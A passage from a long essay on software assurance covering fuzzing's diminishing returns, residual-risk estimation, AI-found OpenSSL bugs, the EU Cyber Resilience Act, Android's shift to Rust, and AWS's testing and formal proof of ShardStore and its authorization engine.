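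Graphics compilers were also hard to prove correct. The standards for graphics languages deliberately leave the precision of arithmetic loose, to suit many kinds of hardware, so a program has no single correct image. Donaldson thought it clearly impossible to verify a compiler against such a loose specification. GraphicsFuzz could still test one, because it only compares the compiler's outputs with each other. It found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that his group tried. One bug let a web page crash Windows 10 as soon as somebody visited it. Others led Apple to fix a memory error in iOS and NVIDIA to fix a fault that froze Linux machines.

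Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and used the tool to improve the official tests for drivers that support Vulkan, a graphics standard. Whenever GraphicsFuzz found a bug in a driver that had passed those tests, engineers reduced the case that triggered it to a short example and added that example to the tests, so later drivers with the same bug would fail.

Donaldson has since returned to verification, because AI models have become good at writing proofs.

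### Each new bug costs more

Fuzzing finds the easy bugs first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how much more computing power it takes to find the next one. Their model treats each random input as a draw from an urn. If one input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs that the fuzzer finds is therefore

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

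where the sum runs over all the bugs. Suppose a program has one bug that a random input triggers once in a million tries, another once in 10 million, another once in 100 million, and so on. After 10 million inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first bug, has a 63% chance of having found the second, and has about a 10% chance of having found the third. Ten times as many inputs move these chances along by one bug. Each additional bug therefore costs ten times as much as the last.

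Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. In most of the experiments, each doubling of the number of machines uncovered about the same number of new bugs, or covered about the same amount of new code. Extra machines were more effective at finding the same bugs faster. With 512 machines instead of one, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute, rather than nearly six hours, for 166 fuzzing runs to reach a crash.

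They rescaled their recordings instead of running 512 machines, counting six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, so they expected finding new bugs to take more computing power in practice. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes this expectation. Its experiments suggest that well-coordinated machines can speed up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines. The rule could still hold with such a speedup. If speed grew with the square of the number of machines, a bug that needed ten times as many inputs would still need about three times as many machines, and the next one would need about three times as many again.

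The rule is good news for defenders who have already searched hard. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs they find. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most another five in a month. With five million machines, the attacker should expect at most 0.75 of a bug. (Böhme and Falk give the chance of a find in that case as about 15%, which seems to leave out the factor of five.)

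A defender still cannot assume that fuzzing has found everything just because it finds little new for a while. When Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer AFL on libxml2, a library that reads XML documents, code coverage grew slowly and then rose sharply. They extended the runs to three months and found two phases of growth, the second much faster than the first would have suggested.

### Estimating what a quiet campaign has missed

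Fuzzing researchers use "residual risk" narrowly to mean the probability that the next input will reveal a new bug. This is hard to estimate from the bug count alone when a campaign has found no bugs. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, therefore start from the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reveals anything new, whether a bug or a piece of code. The residual risk cannot be higher than that, so engineers can stop fuzzing once their estimate of the discovery probability falls below a threshold.

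The estimate comes from a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. It is the number of program paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs run. Suppose a fuzzer has run a billion inputs, each of which took one path, and 20 paths have appeared exactly once. An input picked at random from the billion has a 20 in a billion chance of being the only one that took its path. The next input is in almost the same position relative to the billion before it, so its estimated chance of taking a new path is also 20 in a billion, or 2 × 10⁻⁸. At 10,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would still reach a new path about every 83 minutes.

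The method assumes that every input comes from the same random source. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it adds useful inputs to its corpus and generates new inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that the chance of finding a particular error therefore increases over time, and proposes estimators that correct for this.

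No such correction can cover an attacker who searches differently, because the estimate describes only the next input from this fuzzer, with this harness and this checker. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code outside its search space, and an attacker can write a harness that reaches such code. An attacker can also read the source, or study a recent repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere. The estimate could also have missed Heartbleed, because a normal heartbeat request and a malicious one could take the same branches through OpenSSL's code. A fuzzer without a memory checker might have reported finding nothing new while sending the attack.

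*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models how quickly four search methods exhaust the vulnerabilities they can find. In its projections from fitted curves, simple fuzzers that change inputs blindly stop finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while the other three methods still find new ones after ten years. OpenSSL's recent history is consistent with these projections.

### Who finds OpenSSL's bugs now

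OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing OpenSSL for years when the project released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. Researchers at AISLE, a security company that searches code with an AI system, had reported all 12, as well as the three that OpenSSL announced in September 2025. AISLE dated three of the 12 bugs to between 1998 and 2000.

The most serious of the 12 flaws was, like Heartbleed, a missing length check. When OpenSSL decrypted certain encrypted messages, it copied a value from the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the value would fit. An attacker without a valid key could use this to crash the program and perhaps take control of it. The flaw had been present since OpenSSL 3.0 came out in September 2021, more than seven years after Heartbleed. The project's reviewers had again missed this kind of error, and continuous fuzzing then failed to find it for more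 than four years.

A memory checker could not have caught two other bugs that OpenSSL announced in 2025. Apple reported that some programs could connect to a server without detecting that OpenSSL had failed to confirm the server's identity. An engineer at Red Hat found that a command meant to mark a certificate as rejected for some use marked it as trusted instead. In both cases OpenSSL produced the wrong result without misusing memory, so a fuzzer would have needed an oracle that could check whether the result was correct.

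Despite these finds, Böhme and Falk's results suggest that fuzzing OpenSSL was useful, because it had removed most of the bugs that another fuzzer of the same kind could find with little computing time. But a long run without new bugs gives defenders little evidence about what a new search method would find, and other AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, now search code as well.

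### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, sets a legal standard short of proof for most hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Makers must design these products for a level of security appropriate to the risks and put them on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also test them regularly and repair vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

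Most of these duties fall on companies that sell products, including products that contain OpenSSL. Non-profit bodies that support free software have lighter duties. This partly corrects the incentives behind Heartbleed, when large companies depended on OpenSSL but did little to fund it.

In an older essay, Wheeler calls software high-assurance if convincing evidence shows that no defect can interfere with its key functions, and medium-assurance if its developers made a serious effort to find and remove flaws. The Act requires something close to medium assurance. A product that contained Heartbleed would have met the rule on known vulnerabilities for two years, because nobody who knew of the bug had reported it. The duty to test stops makers from meeting the rule by not looking for vulnerabilities, but it sets no standard for how thoroughly they must test.

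The rule therefore protects users only if defenders find a flaw before attackers do and the repair reaches users before attackers can exploit it. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues detected the first attempts to exploit Heartbleed less than 24 hours after it was announced. Popular sites patched quickly by the standards of the time, yet about 3% of the HTTPS sites among the million most visited were still vulnerable almost two months later. A site whose private key had leaked needed a new key as well as the repair. The Act tries to shorten the delay by requiring automatic security updates by default where they are suitable. It sets no fixed deadline for a repair, and many routers, industrial machines and medical devices cannot install one overnight.

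## Android's move to Rust

Android, Google's phone operating system, is far too large for anyone to prove correct, and fuzzing cannot rule out even one kind of flaw. Google has taken a middle course by establishing one property, memory safety, for as much of the code as possible. Microsoft (2019) traced about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed to memory errors, which had persisted despite intense code review, training and static analysis.

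Since 2019 Google has moved new Android code towards memory-safe languages. Java and Kotlin suit apps, but the lowest layers need closer control of the hardware, so they used to be written in C or C++. Rust offers similar control, and its compiler rejects code that breaks its rules on memory. The static analyser Astrée also checked whole programs for one group of errors, but only if they allocated no memory while running. Rust's designers instead built the information such an analysis needs into the language.

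### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. The program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope, so it cannot free the same memory twice. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references. At any moment, a value may have many references that only read it or a single one that can change it, but never both. No reference may outlive the value it points to.

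The compiler rejects these four lines:

```rust
let mut queue = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &queue[0];
queue.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first item of a list, the third adds an item, and the fourth prints the borrowed one. If the list has no spare room, adding an item moves the list to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and its last line may read freed memory, which an attacker may have overwritten. Rust's compiler rejects the third line because it changes the list while a reference to it is still in use. The Rust program compiles if it prints the borrowed item before adding the new one.

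Like other sound analyses, the Rust compiler's analysis raises false alarms. It rejects the program even though the C++ version works whenever the list has spare room. It can handle millions of lines because it checks each function separately, relying on what other functions declare about their references.

The Rust compiler often cannot determine in advance whether a position lies inside a buffer, so it adds a check that stops the program if the position is outside. With ordinary Rust buffers, the Heartbleed request would have caused a crash instead of a leak, though an attacker might still have used the crash to interrupt the service.

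Rust does not prevent other kinds of mistake. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who forgets to restrict an administrators' page to administrators. A memory-safe program can also encrypt two messages with a keystream meant for only one, or mark a rejected certificate as trusted.

### Unsafe code and the trusted base

An operating system has to control hardware and call code in other languages, and Rust's compiler cannot check either. Programmers put such operations in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they may follow raw pointers, which are memory addresses without the usual guarantees, and call functions whose safety the compiler cannot verify. The borrowing rules still apply to ordinary references. Programmers are supposed to wrap each block in a function that no safe code can misuse, so that reviewers can focus on a small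 part of the program.

Memory safety therefore depends on a trusted base that includes the compiler and all the unsafe code beneath a program, and researchers keep finding faults in both. Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language* reports that in 2021 the university's static analyser, Rudra, doubled the number of known memory-safety bugs in Rust in six and a half hours. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found 46 errors in 37 libraries that call code in other languages.

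Yechan Bae, who worked on Rudra, has since used an AI scanner at Microsoft to search Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program uses. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several bugs, some of which safe code can trigger. The causes included unsafe code that relied on another function not stopping midway or on a user's code behaving correctly. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services have run a contest to prove that the library is free of such errors. Cook and colleagues, who report on the effort, say the library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks.

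The Rust compiler has a bug that went unnoticed for 11 years. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, explains that the compiler sometimes fails to check that a reference will live as long as a data type requires, which lets safe code read freed memory. The Rust project considers accidental harm unlikely because exploiting the bug takes deliberately malicious code. That is reassuring for a company compiling its own engineers' work, but not for a service that runs strangers' programs and relies on the absence of `unsafe` for protection.

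Kobzol warns against simply comparing the number of vulnerabilities reported in Rust and C. Rust's developers treat a library function as faulty if any safe program could use it to cause a memory error, even if no existing program does, whereas C programmers would usually blame the calling program.

### Android's vulnerability counts

Google's earlier count covered vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins, including serious ones from its reward programme, and others that staff reported internally, according to ThreatDown. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* gives the results:

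| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | Under 50 | 24% |

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's latest report, puts memory-safety flaws below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Its chart begins in 2019 and shows the share above 70% through 2021 and below 70% in every year since. The figures cover both Google's own code and open-source code in the platform. The report came out in November, before the year's data was complete, but Android normally patches flaws within 90 days, so Vander Stoep expected the 2025 figure to change little by the end of the year.

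Memory errors' share of Android's vulnerabilities seems to have fallen partly because other flaws became more common. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of the total, Android had about 290 vulnerabilities that year, of which about 70 were of other kinds. If there were just under 50 memory errors in 2024, the total was about 200 and the other kinds had risen to about 150. More code or a more thorough search could account for that rise. Memory errors still fell by more than three-quarters, though Google was also improving its other defences over those years.

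### The near miss in 2025

In 2025 Google found a memory error in Android's Rust code before the error reached a public release. The bug was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, and could make a program write past the end of a buffer.

Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting this overflow. An allocator gives a program blocks of memory as it runs, and Scudo surrounds larger blocks with guard pages, which the program may not touch. The overflow ran through consecutive memory addresses, so it had to hit a guard page before it could damage anything beyond. The resulting crash helped engineers find the bug, but the crash reports did not clearly identify an overflow, which slowed the response until Google corrected them.

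Google still gave the bug a public identifier, CVE-2025-48530, partly so that the patch would get priority. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, and Google is working with manufacturers to make it mandatory. Google is also adding a course on unsafe code to its Rust training.

### What the comparison with C and C++ can show

Vander Stoep uses this near miss to estimate the rate of memory errors in Android's Rust code. One error in about 5 million lines is 0.2 per million. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, so he claims a more than thousandfold reduction.

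An estimate based on one bug is very uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the expected number of such bugs by now were 5.6, Google would have found one or none only about 2.5% of the time. Even 5.6 bugs would be 1.1 per million lines, about 1/900 of the figure for C and C++.

The choice of code matters more, because people have searched the old C and C++ for many years and have had much less time to find flaws in the new Rust. Newer C++ may also be better than the historical average, and Rust code may have received extra scrutiny because it was new to Android. A fairer comparison would use new C++ code that does similar work and that people have searched equally hard, but Vander Stoep gives no figure for this. His data therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the language, but they make it hard to argue that none of it did. Even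 if people had found only one in a hundred of the memory errors in Android's Rust code, it would still have only one-fiftieth as many per line as the C and C++.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical density of memory errors in C and C++, those lines alone would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply, the blocks are isolated, and reviewers examine them more closely.

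Google also compared how smoothly Rust and C++ changes went through development. It grouped changes by size and counted only those by Android platform developers, many of whom use both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

These figures show that safer code need not be slower to write, but they are weaker evidence of the language's effect. Nobody assigned tasks to Rust or C++ at random. If Rust developers more often built new components while C++ developers altered old ones, the Rust developers' changes might have gone more smoothly in any language. For memory errors, at least, there is a known mechanism, because Rust's compiler rejects code that would cause them.

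### Why Google starts with new code

Google has not tried to rewrite all its old code. Engineers gradually find and fix flaws in that code, so the total number of flaws falls if new code adds fewer than they remove.

Suppose a system has 1,000 memory errors, engineers fix 15% of the remaining errors each year, and new C and C++ code adds 150 a year. The total stays at 1,000. If all new code were free of memory errors, only about 380 would remain after six years, without anyone rewriting the old code. If new code added 75 a year, about 690 would remain. Android is still adding C++, though its own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ in the first three quarters of 2025.

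The real decline is probably less regular, since the easiest flaws tend to be fixed first. Old code can also stay dangerous for years. In November 2026, Google patched a critical memory error in C++ code that makes preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice. An attacker could exploit the error without the user tapping anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* reports that 43.6% of active devices run versions of Android that no longer receive fixes.

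Google therefore replaces some of the old code that attackers can most easily reach. Its Chrome browser now uses Rust to read PNG images and web fonts. The Pixel 10's modem, which handles the mobile connection, uses a Rust component to look up internet addresses. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that rewriting the whole modem was unrealistic, because its tens of megabytes of code have built up over decades and much of it is secret.

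### What US agencies ask for

In February 2024 *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report from the White House cyber director, urged software makers to adopt memory-safe languages and recommended formal methods as a complement. Later that year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI asked makers of existing products written in unsafe languages to publish a memory-safety plan by the start of 2026, but neither this request nor the report was binding.

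The US government continued to give this advice after the change of administration in 2025. That June, CISA and the National Security Agency published a joint guide to memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory errors. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the guide as saying that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities". In August 2026 CISA again asked companies to eliminate common classes of vulnerability and publish roadmaps for the rest. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain why years of voluntary pledges had achieved so little. Rewriting a large C or C++ program can take years and cost a great deal.

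A rule on programming languages would be easier to enforce than the Cyber Resilience Act's testing requirement, because an inspector with the source code could see which parts are written in Rust and list every unsafe block.

### One class of bugs

Critics can object that Rust prevents one class of bugs but does not secure a whole system. An attacker who cannot find a memory error can look for another kind of flaw, and there appear to be plenty, based on Android's own figures. CISA's review also lists injection flaws, where a program runs an attacker's data as a command, and broken access control among the main routes for real attacks. The Android tool that left the cropped-out part of a picture in the file could have had the same fault if it had been written in safe Rust.

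Vander Stoep replies that memory errors are unusually powerful and that attackers can chain them to get past other defences. A correct check of a user's permissions is useless if an attacker can overwrite the memory that holds the result. Memory safety therefore makes other protections more dependable. It also removes flaws that nobody has found yet, whichever inputs an attacker chooses.

This is a good argument for making memory safety a minimum requirement, but it does not answer the objection for software that mainly controls who may see what. A single logic error in such a program can expose everything it protects, and no compiler can detect the error unless somebody has stated the access rules precisely.

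## Amazon's storage and authorization services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has stated its access rules precisely enough to prove that its authorization engine follows them. The engine decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 AWS services. For ShardStore, a program that stores customers' data, AWS engineers decided against full proof and relied mainly on testing. AWS depends heavily on both programs and employs people who can write proofs, so comparing the two decisions helps show when proof is worth the effort.

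### Why ShardStore's engineers declined full proof

ShardStore runs on the machines that hold the data in S3, Amazon's storage service. Its basic job is to save data under a key and later return or delete it. But it also has to work fast, survive power cuts and free up disk space while serving requests, so it takes 44,048 lines of Rust. In 2021, when Amazon was still rolling it out, it already held hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

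A program can be memory-safe and still lose a customer's data. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues did not try to prove that ShardStore never loses data, because they considered full proof impractical for a storage system of its size and complexity (*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*, 2021). VeriBetrKV, a storage system that researchers had verified, needed seven lines of proof for every line of code. At that rate, ShardStore would have needed about 300,000 lines of proof.

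ShardStore's engineers also changed the code constantly and had not settled every detail of what it should do. Bornholt and colleagues wanted checks that these engineers could maintain after the specialists had left.

Some failures also had limited consequences. S3 keeps copies of customers' data on several machines, so a bug that corrupts one machine's data after a crash causes expensive repair work but no permanent loss. Copies give less protection against a bug that affects all of them at once.

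### Testing against a reference model

The team first wrote reference models, which are small, simple programs that define the intended behaviour. For example, ShardStore's index records where each piece of data is on the disk. The real index is a complicated tree stored on the disk itself, while its reference model is an ordinary table in memory, which a programmer can check by reading it. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the real program.

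A reference model solves the oracle problem, because it supplies the right answer for any sequence of operations. A test then works like this:

1. An engineer lists the operations to test, such as saving, reading and deleting data. The list also includes restarts and background tasks such as freeing disk space.
2. The testing tool generates a random sequence of these operations, with random keys and data.
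3. It applies each operation to both the real program and the model. Restarts and background tasks do nothing in the model, because they should not change what is stored.
4. After each operation it compares the two answers, then checks that both programs hold the same data under the same keys.
5. If they differ, the tool removes or simplifies operations for as long as the test still fails, so that the engineer gets a short example.

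The last step can save a lot of work. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 kilobytes. The tool reduced it to six operations, including one crash and two writes of a single byte each.

Completely random testing would be mostly wasted effort, since a random key would almost never match one the test had already used. The tool therefore favours keys that already have data stored under them, and data sizes close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. The team also tried copying the pattern of real customer traffic, but this made no difference. They avoided further tuning because it could build their own assumptions into the tests. They ran tens of millions of test sequences before each release.

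### Crashes and thread orderings

Crashes complicate the comparison, because ShardStore may lose data it had not finished writing. Each write therefore returns an object that the test can query to learn whether the data is safely on the disk. The test simulates a crash, varies how much of the data in memory reached the disk, restarts the program, and checks that it can read everything reported as safe. A program could pass this check by never reporting anything as safe, so a second check requires that everything be reported as safe after an orderly shutdown.

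These tests found a bug that a human tester would probably never have thought of. ShardStore put a two-byte marker at the start of each block of data and the same random identifier at both ends, so that it could recognise a complete block. The bug could occur when the last bytes of a block spilled onto a second disk page and a crash lost that page. After restarting, ShardStore would write a new block on that page. If the new block's marker matched the lost bytes of the old identifier, the old block would look complete again. The task that frees disk space would then skip the new block and make it unreadable. If two bytes had spilled over, the chance of a match was one in 65,536. The developer found the bug before submitting the change for review.

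ShardStore also handles many requests at once, and the result can depend on the order in which its threads take their steps. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and even a fairly small test of the whole program has tens of thousands of steps. The team used a model checker called Loom to explore all the orderings of small, critical pieces of code. For larger tests they wrote Shuttle, which tries orderings at random.

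Loom caught a bug in which one thread had written part of the index to the disk but had not yet recorded where. A second thread, which was freeing disk space, found that nothing referred to this data and discarded it. The first thread then recorded the location of data that no longer existed. The team found no effective way to test crashes and simultaneous operations together, so they left that combination unchecked.

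They did prove one narrow property, that no sequence of bytes up to a certain length can crash the code that reads data back from the disk. They fuzzed that code on longer sequences.

### What the checks caught and missed

The checks stopped 16 problems before they reached customers. Five involved ordinary operations, five crashes, and six simultaneous operations. Most could have lost or corrupted data. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, which supports Regehr's point that specifications need debugging too.

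Bornholt and colleagues knew of no bug that had reached customers because the checks missed it, though they could not rule one out. A human reviewer found a bug that the tests should have caught. It was in code that runs only when data is missing from a cache, a store of recently used data, and the tests used a cache so large that this rarely happened. With a smaller cache, the tests found the bug. The missed bug was one reason the team began to measure which code the tests reached.

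Two specialists worked on the checks full time for nine months, and a third for three months. The models and tests came to 8,872 lines, about 20% of the size of the program. ShardStore's own engineers, none of whom had a background in formal methods, soon took over most of the work. They also used the models as stand-ins for the real components in other tests, which gave them a practical reason to keep the models current.

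The figure of 16 comes from the team that built the checks, and nobody measured how many of these problems Amazon's other tests would have caught. The checks also share fuzzing's weakness against attackers who study the code, but ShardStore is less exposed than OpenSSL because customers cannot choose its keys directly. Another part of S3 translates their requests first.

### Why Amazon proved its authorization engine

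AWS customers write policies that say who may do what with their data. The authorization engine compares each request with these policies and decides in three steps:

1. If any matching rule denies the request, refuse it.
2. Otherwise, if any matching rule allows the request, allow it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

A mistake in the authorization engine could expose private data or lock customers out of many services at once. The engine makes more than a billion decisions a second, according to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025). AWS already tested it, reviewed every change several times and hired outside firms to try to break in. But after about a decade of use, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be confident that a complex change would not disrupt some customer. In 2019 they decided they needed more assurance, largely so they could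 keep changing the engine safely.

Frequent change had been a reason not to prove ShardStore correct, because its intended behaviour was still developing. The authorization engine, by contrast, had to keep giving the answers that customers already relied on. Engineers who rewrite its code to make it faster can prove the new version against the same specification, and when they add a feature, they can prove that the new specification agrees with the old one on existing uses.

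The old engine was written in Java, and the available proof tools handled its code poorly. The team therefore spent four years building a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct. They wrote a specification of what the old engine did and proved 52 properties of the specification, including that a denial always overrides a permission. Then they proved that the new code gives the same answer as the specification for every request.

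The specification could be simple because it did not have to be fast. One part, about a dozen lines long, decides whether a name matches a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg", where the star stands for any characters. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the text. The fast version takes 220 lines, half of which exist only for the proof. In total, the engine has 2,751 lines of working code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof, about four times as many.

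The proof relies on 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's standard libraries, and it does not cover the compiler that translates the engine's Dafny code into the Java that AWS runs. The team designed this compiler to produce readable Java so that engineers who did not know Dafny could review the result. They also tested the compiler on randomly generated programs and found several bugs.

### Comparing the two engines on live traffic

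The specification described the old engine, so the team could test its accuracy by comparing the two. Early tests found 13 differences. In 2023 the team moved on to shadow testing, in which the old and new engines evaluated the same real requests but only the old engine's answers took effect. They began with 0.1% of requests and worked up to 100%.

Shadow testing found seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to simplify the proofs. They reasoned that nobody could need that precision, since policy changes can take seconds to spread through the cloud. But the old engine compared milliseconds, and sometimes this changed its decision. The proof could not have revealed the problem, because the new code and its specification both omitted milliseconds.

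The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, roughly 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. By the zero-failure formula from aviation, this gives 99% confidence that mismatches occur on fewer than 4.6 requests in 10¹⁵, which could still mean one about every two and a half days. This limit does not apply to an attacker's requests, but the proof covers them, provided the specification gives the right answer for them.

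Shadow testing also could not find mistakes that both engines shared. The 52 proved properties helped here, because some came from AWS's public documentation rather than the old code. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 without incident. It kept the old one running in the background for another month and found no differences between them. The new engine was about three times as fast.

### Proofs that broke after unrelated edits

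As the project grew, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, often in a part that nobody had touched. Researchers call this problem proof instability or brittleness. Repairing the proofs delayed releases by up to 14 days.

To use a statement about all values, an automatic solver has to pick particular values to try, and it picks them by rules of thumb. Donaldson explains that the outcome depends on the exact form of the problem, so even reordering two assertions can make a proof fail. If this happens when engineers need to release an urgent security fix, they have to either wait or release it unproved.

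Chakarov and colleagues reduced the problem by running all proofs in one standard cloud environment, which removed differences between engineers' computers and cut the checking time from 30 minutes to less than 10. They also repeated each proof with different random settings in the solver and measured how much its workload varied. They treated a large variation as a sign that the proof was fragile, and they blocked changes that made the proofs much less stable.

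The team then rewrote the most fragile proofs, hiding definitions that the solver did not need and spelling out more of the steps. This lengthened the proof for the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100. The solver's workload on the worst parts fell about a hundredfold, and the number of fragile proof steps across the project fell from 41 to 4. The team did more of the work by hand, but the resulting proofs survived later changes.

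### Which components justify the cost

Amazon's engineers choose among many methods between ordinary testing and full proof. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how S3's engineers used model checking when they changed the service so that reads would always return a file's latest version. The model checker found several design errors before they reached the code. Other teams deliberately cause faults in their systems to test them. Engineers at Amazon's online store ran 733 such experiments before the 2024 Prime Day sale.

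Brooker and Desai consider proof worth a large investment for "critical security boundaries such as authorization and virtualization". Virtualization lets several customers share a computer without gaining access to each other's data. AWS uses a program called Firecracker for this, and engineers proved key properties of the simulated devices through which a customer's untrusted system communicates with the host. For Cedar, a newer language for access policies, AWS proved properties of a reference model and then tested the working Rust code against it. This takes less work than proving the working code, but the code could still differ from the model on an untested request.

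Both authors work at AWS, so they have reason to present its methods favourably. A 2025 interview study gives a wider view. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people with experience of proving programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews, leaving out one person who turned out to lack relevant experience. Of the 30, 21 worked in universities or the public sector and 9 in industry, though 27 discussed industrial projects. The table sets their criteria beside the two Amazon programs:

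| Criterion | Interviewees who raised it | ShardStore in 2021 | Authorization engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How critical the software is | 22 of 29 | Could lose data, though other machines hold copies | Could expose data across 200 services |
| Whether the requirements are well defined | 11 of 29 | Still changing in places | Public rules and an existing engine to match |
| How widely people use it | 8 of 29 | S3's customers | Customers of more than 200 services |
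| Size and complexity | 6 of 29 | 44,048 lines | 2,751 lines |
| How stable it is | 4 of 29 | Code and behaviour both changing | Behaviour mostly fixed, code changing |

For security, it also matters how easily attackers can reach the software. The authorization engine has the stronger case here too, because its whole purpose is to decide on outsiders' requests.

The counts cover what people brought up in open conversation, so someone who did not mention stability may still consider it important. The sample also leans towards people who favour proof, since 17 of the 30 help to develop the tools they use. Even so, 10 of the 29 brought up cost as a barrier, and one called proof "ridiculously expensive". Twelve said proofs are hard to maintain as code changes, and eight complained of instability. Thirteen recommended combining proof with other methods such as testing, or had done so themselves.

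Brugger and colleagues notice that some of the advice they collected conflicts. Proof is easier if engineers plan for it from the start, but early code changes the most, and every change can break a proof. Amazon avoided this conflict with its authorization engine by starting from a program whose behaviour had settled over a decade. A company with a new product cannot do this, but it can put the security decisions in a small component and settle that component's behaviour first.

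### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company estimates that proof would cost $3 million more than thorough testing over a program's lifetime, including the cost of repairing proofs after changes. It also estimates that proof would cut the chance of a serious breach over that time from 5% to 1%. If a breach would cost L, proof reduces the expected loss by 4% of L. It pays for itself when

L > $3 million / (0.05 − 0.01) = $75 million

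These figures are invented, and a real company would find the two probabilities very hard to estimate. It may have a better idea of what a breach would cost. At $500 million, proof pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a breach by more than 0.6 percentage points. Managers may find it easier to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible than to estimate both probabilities.

The answer also depends on whose losses the company counts. If a breach would cost the company $30 million and its customers $100 million, the total is well above the break-even point, but the company's share is well below it. A company that counts only its own losses will then choose testing, even though proof would be better for the company and its customers together.

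The probabilities can change even if nobody edits the program. The 5% depends on how many flaws remain and on how likely attackers are to find one, so better search tools raise it. They can also raise the 1%, which covers errors in the specification, flaws in the trusted base, and ways in that do not involve the proved component at all, such as a stolen password. The break-even point can therefore move in either direction:

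| Situation | Chance of breach without proof | Chance of breach with proof | Proof pays if a breach costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5% | 1% | $75 million |
| Attackers get better at finding flaws in the component | 15% | 2% | $23 million |
| Attackers get much better at getting in by other routes | 52% | 50% | $150 million |

In the second case, proof becomes worthwhile for many more companies. In the third, attackers would often succeed whether or not the component was proved, so the company might do better to spend the $3 million on closing the other routes. The cost of proof can also change, especially now that AI models can write some of the proofs. A company that decided against proof on sound figures may therefore need to repeat the calculation when a new method of finding bugs appears, even if its own software hasn't changed.

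## The seL4 operating-system kernel

The proof of Amazon's authorization engine assumes that the underlying operating system works correctly. Every operating system has a kernel, which decides which program runs next, which memory each program may use, and which programs may exchange messages. The kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. An attacker who controls it can read or change the memory of every program above it, including programs proved correct.

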